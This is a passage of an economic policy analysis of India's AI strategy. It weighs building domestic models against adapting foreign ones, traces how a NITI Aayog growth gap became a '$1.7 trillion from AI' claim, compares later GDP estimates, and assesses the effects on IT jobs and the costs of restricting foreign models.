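A shortage of chips need not stop India from training a very large model once. But besides the final run, engineers use a lot of computing power on experiments and failed attempts, and still more on the later stages of training that teach a model to reason and act as an agent. They have to repeat this work to keep up as the most advanced models improve. BharatGen's funding of ₹988.6 crore is about $110 million, while the World Bank estimates that building the most advanced systems from scratch costs billions of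 dollars.

### Whether to build or to use

Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, argued at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November that India should build its own AI. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, and compared this with colonial India, which exported cotton and imported cloth. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports his warning that India could become a "digital colony" if it only rents AI.

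The comparison with cotton exports is right about who profits, since Indians' conversations help improve foreign models and the owners of those models collect the fees. But an Indian hospital that sends a record abroad, unlike a trader who shipped cotton to Manchester, still has the record and can train an Indian model on it. Business customers can also keep their text out of training. Building a model in India would not end the data exports unless people preferred it to ChatGPT.

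After the US restriction in June, the brokerage Bernstein wrote that "AI is the next fighter jet," according to IANS's *India Must Build Its Own AI Models to Avoid Foreign Dependence* (2026). Bernstein warned that companies relying on "borrowed models" could end up one or two generations behind American and Chinese competitors.

Today that argument works against building general models. Sarvam compared its 105B model with larger systems of the previous generation, while open-weight models that an Indian company can download for free are about three months behind the frontier. A company that switched to Indian models would therefore end up about a generation behind, which is what the switch was meant to avoid. Fighter jets are also a less encouraging precedent than Bernstein intended. India builds its own light fighter, the Tejas, with an American engine, and late engines have delayed deliveries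 of the aircraft.

Bernstein advised Indian developers to build specialised models, a more modest goal than its slogan suggested. It wanted them to train these models on data that foreign companies don't have, to give Indian developers an advantage.

In 2024 Nandan Nilekani said India should leave building the largest models to Silicon Valley and use those models to build small ones quickly. He sees voice as the only practical way to bring AI to everyone, because hundreds of millions of Indians still use basic phones. Raghavan agrees that AI for India has to put voice first, and says that about 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language. The two camps are also linked through AI4Bharat, a research centre that Nilekani's donations funded and that Kumar helped to found before Sarvam.

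They disagree about whether India should also pay for large general models. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), whose Indian launch was the occasion for Vaishnaw's October speech, recommends that countries first *adopt* existing AI tools, then *adapt* them to local languages, institutions and data, and only then *advance* the technology by building frontier models and the infrastructure for them. Each step needs more money and skill than the one before.

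The World Bank expects developing countries to benefit most from adapting existing AI tools. It thinks they don't need all-purpose models of their own, but that importing tools is not enough. It also wants national systems to work with several suppliers, because a few companies in a few countries control the best models. Its examples of success are mostly modest, such as weather forecasts that help farmers decide what to plant.

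Sarvam roughly followed this order, adapting Mistral's model first and then training its own. But in April, a company starting from gpt-oss-120B, which is free to adapt, would have begun at 33 on the Intelligence Index, while the model Sarvam trained from scratch scored 18. For a state that wants a good Marathi assistant for farmers next year, adapting a foreign model is probably the better use of money.

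Training from scratch taught Sarvam's engineers how to collect the data, run thousands of chips and recover when training goes wrong. The index can't measure these skills. If foreign developers stopped publishing weights, India would need people who had them, and it could not train them quickly. The World Bank's advice is about development, so it is less useful to a defence ministry that fears a long cut-off.

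That is a good reason to keep funding a few capable teams, but not to fund 12 developers equally or try to match frontier models. The government could judge the teams by whether each new model narrows the gap with the best open-weight models, and stop funding teams that fall further behind. It would first have to publish results on the same tests for all 20 models, which would also show what "80 per cent" meant.

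## Where the $1.7 trillion projection comes from

The $1.7 trillion figure began as the think tank NITI Aayog's calculation of how much larger India's economy would be in 2035 if it grew by 8% a year instead of 5.7%. NITI Aayog expected AI to supply between $1 trillion and $1.4 trillion of the difference, but a government note four weeks later credited AI with all of it. Other estimates from 2026 are much lower.

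### How a growth gap became an AI forecast

The two paths come from *AI for Viksit Bharat*, which the think-tank NITI Aayog prepared with the consulting firm McKinsey and launched in New Delhi on 15 September 2025. "Viksit Bharat" means "developed India", the government's goal for 2047. Vaishnaw spoke at the launch, and Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation* quotes him saying, "Technology should be allowed to evolve first." Almost thirteen months later, he promised a paper on regulating AI.

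NITI Aayog started from an economy of $3.6 trillion in 2024. Eleven years of growth at each rate gives

$3.6 trillion × 1.057¹¹ ≈ $6.6 trillion

$3.6 trillion × 1.08¹¹ ≈ $8.4 trillion

NITI Aayog's own totals are $6.6 trillion at 5.7% growth, which it called India's current rate, and $8.3 trillion at 8%, the government's aspiration. The $1.7 trillion is the difference between these totals, and the calculation doesn't include AI. Rounding in the starting figure could explain why NITI Aayog's totals differ slightly from the ones calculated above.

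The $1.7 trillion is also the gap between the two paths in a single year, 2035. Over all eleven years, the faster path would produce roughly $8.6 trillion more in total.

NITI Aayog then estimated how much of the gap AI could close. It expected 30–35% to come from industries adopting AI, 20–30% from using AI in research and development, and 15–20% from new kinds of technology services. These add up to 65–85%, so even at the high end, at least 15% had to come from something other than AI. Zee Business correctly reported AI's contribution as $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

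On the day of the launch, IANS's *AI could add $1.9 trillion to Indian economy by 2035* gave a higher figure. It probably came from the top of NITI Aayog's range for 18 fast-growing industries, many of which would grow mainly for reasons other than AI. A day later, Entrepreneur India's headline, *AI Could Add up to USD 1.7 Trillion to India’s Economy* (2025), attributed the whole gap between the two growth paths to AI, although the article described the paths accurately.

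The government made the same mistake on 12 October 2025. PIB's *Transforming India with AI* (2025) listed as a key takeaway that "AI could add $1.7 trillion to India's economy by 2035". It did not explain how the figure was calculated, but its references include NITI Aayog's report. The same evening, Lokmat Times' *AI could add $1.7 trillion to India's economy by 2035* (2025) presented the figure as a government estimate, and PIB repeated the figure in December.

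The growth gap is a much more likely source of the $1.7 trillion figure than another calculation that gives the same number. NITI Aayog also wrote that AI could add $17–26 trillion to the world economy over a decade and that India could capture 10–15% of this. The low ends of these ranges give $1.7 trillion, but the high ends give $3.9 trillion, and it would be odd to publish only the lowest value.

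PIB's figure overstates NITI Aayog's own estimate by 20% to 65%. It also depends heavily on the growth rate assumed for the slower path. In October 2026, Bloomberg Economics forecast that India would grow 6.9% that year. At that rate from 2024 onward, India's economy would reach $7.5 trillion in 2035, only about $0.9 trillion short of the 8% path. The contribution attributed to AI would almost halve without any change in what AI can do. One year's forecast doesn't establish a trend, but a sound estimate of AI's value should not be this sensitive to how fast India grows without it.

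### What NITI Aayog assumed

NITI Aayog's estimate of $500–600 billion from AI adoption in 2035 comes from a McKinsey model that covers 16 sectors, about 850 occupations and more than 2,100 work activities. For each sector, the model estimates how much of the work AI could take over by 2035. That share depends on what the technology can do, when usable products arrive, and whether they cost less than Indian workers. The model's definition of AI includes data analytics and robots as well as language models.

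Most of the gain comes from the next step. Suppose a sector has 100 people who each produce one unit of output a year, and AI takes over the work of ten of them. NITI Aayog assumed that those ten would find other work in the same sector and produce as much as before, or up to 20% less. The sector's output would then rise by 8–10%, to 108–110 units.

If only five of the ten found new work, output would rise by 5% at most. If none did, the sector would produce the same 100 units with 90 people, and the owners would save ten salaries. The wider economy could still gain if prices fell and people spent the savings elsewhere. But the estimate counts extra output from displaced workers, who can produce it only if employers need them. NITI Aayog accepts that India must find new demand at home and abroad to turn productivity gains into growth.

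The $500–600 billion figure also depends on companies adopting AI faster than they otherwise would, though NITI Aayog describes India as historically slow to adopt it.

The research estimate uses a different method. NITI Aayog chose 18 industries, including drugs, cloud services, semiconductors and space technology, whose combined revenue was $640–750 billion in 2023. It projected that revenue to 2035 and converted the increase into GDP. It then selected ten industries where it thought AI would be the main cause of growth, worth $380–660 billion, and attributed $280–475 billion of this, or almost three-quarters, to AI. If it had attributed half, AI's contribution would be $190–330 billion.

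Only a small part of these totals comes from detailed studies of particular industries. Banking and manufacturing, which NITI Aayog studied for the adoption channel, account for $135–155 billion, about a quarter of that channel's total. Pharmaceuticals and vehicles, which it studied for the research channel, account for less than a tenth of that channel's total.

Outlook Business added the first two channels and got $780 billion to $1.075 trillion. The third, technology services, accounts for the remaining $255–340 billion, and NITI Aayog left the details to a separate publication. According to PIB, India's whole technology sector was on course for revenue of just over $280 billion in 2025. Innovation in technology services would therefore have to add about as much to GDP as the entire sector's expected revenue that year, on top of the growth already expected. The projection may also count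 some output twice, because the ten research industries include cloud services and AI software.

McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and two of its partners sat on the expert council for the report, as did the Tata group's chairman, N. Chandrasekaran. AI Spectrum India's *NITI Aayog's new AI report projects $600 billion GDP boost by 2035* asks whether McKinsey's role tilted the report towards industry's priorities, and points out that the Cabinet never approved the report as policy. These concerns are a reason to check the assumptions, especially the one that displaced workers will be as productive in new jobs, but they are not a reason to dismiss the result.

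NITI Aayog's estimates could also be too low. It based them on the technology of 2025 and how it expected that technology to develop, and AI has improved very quickly since then. It acknowledged that unforeseen breakthroughs would shape the growth. Better models would let AI do more work, though companies would still have to adopt them.

### Three estimates from late 2026

Three estimates published in October and November 2026 are hard to compare with the $1.7 trillion because each measures something different.

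Bloomberg Economics expressed its estimate as growth. Its chief economist, Tom Orlik, says in Business Standard's *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026) that AI could add as much as 0.9 percentage points a year if it mainly helps people do their jobs. If it replaces them instead, he expects the gains to go mostly to business owners and early investors. He says nobody yet knows which will happen.

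An extra 0.9 points of growth a year from 2024 would add about $0.65 trillion by 2035, based on NITI Aayog's starting figure and slower growth path. This simple calculation is not Orlik's, and it is generous because he expects productivity gains to take three to five years. If the extra growth began only in 2030, it would add about $0.3 trillion by 2035.

Cognizant, an American IT services company with most of its staff in India, estimates that realistic levels of AI adoption could add $28–84 billion a year to India's GDP (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *AI adoption could add up to $84 billion annually to India's GDP*). Each year's GDP would be higher by that amount, so adding up ten years of it would not give a number comparable with NITI Aayog's.

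According to IANS's *AI could add $79 billion to India's economy in a decade* (2026), the Ayre Think Tank's middle estimate is that AI would make India's GDP $79.1 billion higher after a decade, with a range of $39.6 billion to $118.7 billion. The online-gambling entrepreneur Calvin Ayre founded the think tank.

The table converts all of these to extra GDP in 2035, assuming 5.7% growth without the extra AI. Cognizant named no target year, so its range is scaled up in line with the economy. Ayre's ten-year period ends in 2036, which makes little difference.

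| Estimate | As published | Extra GDP in 2035 | Share of a $6.6 trillion economy | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIB | $1.7 trillion by 2035 | $1.7 trillion | 26% | 2.3 points |
| NITI Aayog, all three channels | 65–85% of the growth gap | $1.0–1.4 trillion | 16–21% | 1.4–1.9 points |
| Bloomberg Economics | Up to 0.9 points a year | Up to $0.65 trillion | Up to 10% | Up to 0.9 points |
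| Cognizant | $28–84 billion a year | $0.05–0.14 trillion | 0.7–2.1% | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Ayre | $79 billion after ten years | $0.08 trillion | 1.2% | 0.1 points |

PIB's figure is more than twice Bloomberg Economics' upper limit and about twenty times Ayre's middle estimate. The estimates differ partly because NITI Aayog counts robots and whole new industries, while Cognizant counts employee productivity. Most of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about how much of the time AI saves will turn into extra output.

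Cognizant's study shows how large that disagreement can be. Cognizant calculated a theoretical ceiling of $830 billion a year, which would require every worker in India to use AI and every productivity gain to become output. It says the ceiling is not a forecast and puts the realistic range at 3–10% of that figure. As a share of the economy, the ceiling is about as large as the top of NITI Aayog's range.

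Its survey of 700 employees and 75 senior executives helps explain the gap. Among the employees, 97% said AI had made them more productive, by 15% on average. But 84% of the executives had seen no reduction in costs, 91% had seen no effect on revenue, and 37% had paused or stopped AI projects because the returns were unclear. The executives estimated that only 36% of their employees had access to AI tools, although 74% of the employees surveyed had completed AI training.

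People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the 15% is weak evidence. The executives' answers are more informative, but they describe 2026 and don't rule out large gains by 2035. The survey covered employees of established companies, while about 490 million Indians work informally, by PIB's count. Orlik expects little immediate effect on jobs such as farming.

Cognizant earns money by installing AI for other companies, so it has a reason to publish high estimates. That makes its modest range more believable than the same range from a critic of the industry. Bloomberg Economics has the least to gain from AI spending, but its figure is an upper limit that Orlik gave in an interview. The most reasonable expectation for 2035 seems to lie between Cognizant's range and his limit. AI would then raise India's GDP by between 1% and 10%, still a large gain from one technology.

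### Jobs in IT services

In September 2025, NITI Aayog assumed that displaced workers would stay employed in their sectors. Its October report, *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), written with the consulting firm BCG and the industry association NASSCOM, is hard to reconcile with that assumption. It projects that if India carries on as usual, two of the most exposed sectors might lose around two million jobs between them. Technology services employed 7.5–8 million people in 2023, and that number could fall to 6 million by 2031. Customer service could shrink from 2–2.5 million jobs to 1.8 million.

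NITI Aayog thought that, with the right policies, technology services could grow to 10 million jobs and customer service to 3.1 million. One of the report's forewords includes the figure of "up to 4 million new opportunities" in technology. This figure also seems to be the gap between two scenarios, because 10 million is 4 million more than the bad outcome but only 2–2.5 million more than the number employed in 2023.

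It most strongly recommends a national programme to train people in AI. Training would help a software tester whose work AI takes over if employers are hiring people with the new skills. In its note, PIB answers the question of unemployment by citing a NASSCOM forecast that India's pool of AI professionals would roughly double to 1.25 million by 2027. That would add about 600,000 specialists, fewer than half the 1.5 million or more technology jobs that NITI Aayog thought India could lose.

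These jobs showed signs of pressure by 2026. Outsourcing companies have traditionally charged for the hours their staff work, so a tool that halves the hours also halves the bill. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026), a Reuters report from August, describes clients demanding steep price cuts and using AI to do some of the work themselves. In response, TCS, Infosys and others are tying more of their fees to results. Sangeetha (2026), in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*, reports that the ratings agency Crisil expects slow growth in revenue and staff this financial year and next.

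Reports on staff numbers conflict. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports a small net increase at the five largest companies between April and September. A day earlier, Mathrubhumi reported data from the staffing firm Xpheno showing that headcount at major IT companies had fallen by 3% in 2026. The two counts may cover different companies and months. Neither shows the collapse some people feared, but the lack of hiring will affect young graduates even if nobody loses a job.

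Profits have held up better than hiring. HCLTech's workforce shrank by 3,292 between April and June while its profit rose 20.3% from a year earlier, according to ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026). *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) found that most large IT companies kept or improved their margins from July to September, partly through AI. This resembles Orlik's less hopeful case, in which owners receive most of the gains. It is early evidence from one industry, though, and weak client demand would also slow hiring.

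### What foreign model owners would receive

Some of the value that AI adds in India would go to foreign suppliers. If an Indian bank pays an American company $10 million for a model and uses it to produce $30 million of extra services, India's GDP rises by only $20 million, because the model is an import. NITI Aayog's published method uses the cost of AI to estimate how soon each sector adopts it, but has no step that deducts such payments from the extra output.

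GDP can also overstate what Indians earn. When an American company owns a data centre in Mumbai, its profits there count towards India's GDP even if the company sends them abroad. The $300 billion of planned data centres could therefore raise GDP by much more than they raise Indian incomes.

Fees for using models are probably a small share of the gain at present. For example, drafting the discharge summary costs ₹3.60 with Claude Opus 5.5. If the draft saves five minutes of a doctor's time, assumed to be worth ₹600 an hour, the hospital gains time worth ₹50 and pays about 7% of that to Anthropic and its suppliers. Agents that work for hours use far more tokens, so their fees could be much higher. But as long as hospitals can switch to Kimi or Sarvam, Anthropic can't charge them much more than those models cost, except for work that those models do badly.

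### Whether restricting foreign models would cost growth

Sarvam's model can produce the same summary for about ₹0.15, which saves ₹3.45 and keeps the fee in India. But at ₹600 an hour, ₹3.45 buys only about 21 seconds of the doctor's time. If the Indian draft takes her more than 21 extra seconds to correct, the hospital loses money by switching. If the two drafts are equally good, the hospital should switch without being required to. A restriction on foreign models changes the outcome only where users would otherwise prefer them, and in those cases it usually has an immediate cost.

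For the whole economy, the main loss would come from slower adoption. NITI Aayog's projected gain of $500–600 billion from adoption builds up over eleven years. If it grew evenly and a restriction delayed every sector by a year, GDP in 2035 would be about $45–55 billion lower. This rough estimate could be too high, because the restriction would not affect robots or older software, or too low, because a permanently weaker model could do more harm than a delay.

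The policy officials described in November is much narrower. If it covered departments and state-owned companies that make up an assumed 5% of the economy, a year's delay would cost $2–3 billion by the same reasoning. A government could reasonably pay that to protect defence secrets, whose value GDP doesn't measure. The cost would be even smaller if the rule allowed foreign open-weight models on Indian servers, because the best of these are only about three months behind.

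Restrictions could also raise output in two ways. The first is by reducing the damage from a cut-off. In the extreme case where everything India gains from adopting AI depends on American models, an eighteen-day outage like the one in June 2026 would cost about $27 billion in 2035, and a year-long cut-off would cost $550 billion. Restrictions that kept India a year behind would cost about $50 billion a year, so they would be worth it only if the chance of a year-long cut-off were above 9% in any given year. If fallback models preserved 80% of the gain during a cut-off, the chance would have to be above 45%. Fallback models therefore provide most of the protection of a broad restriction at a much lower cost.

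NITI Aayog warned that a lack of funding, chip shortages and export controls could delay the computers needed for drug research by 18 to 24 months. A rule against foreign models would not prevent this delay.

The second possible gain is a stronger Indian AI industry. Guaranteed government customers would give Indian developers income and experience, and might put some of India's idle chips to use. If these developers eventually matched foreign ones, India would keep more of the profit and could export the models. Such protection works best when companies also have to win customers elsewhere, because a ministry with no alternative will buy a poor model as readily as a good one. The government could get much of the benefit by paying for Indian models in open competition, without banning foreign ones.

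India's IT companies have the most to lose from a broad restriction. In *Indian IT industry wants to take on ‘unglamorous’ AI work*, Punit (2026) describes their hope of winning the routine work of deploying AI for American companies. Most of those clients will want American models, and engineers who use the same models for Indian customers gain experience they can sell abroad. A rule limited to defence and other critical departments would hardly affect this business, but one that covered banks, hospitals and private companies could damage the technology-services channel, from which NITI Aayog expects $255–340 billion.
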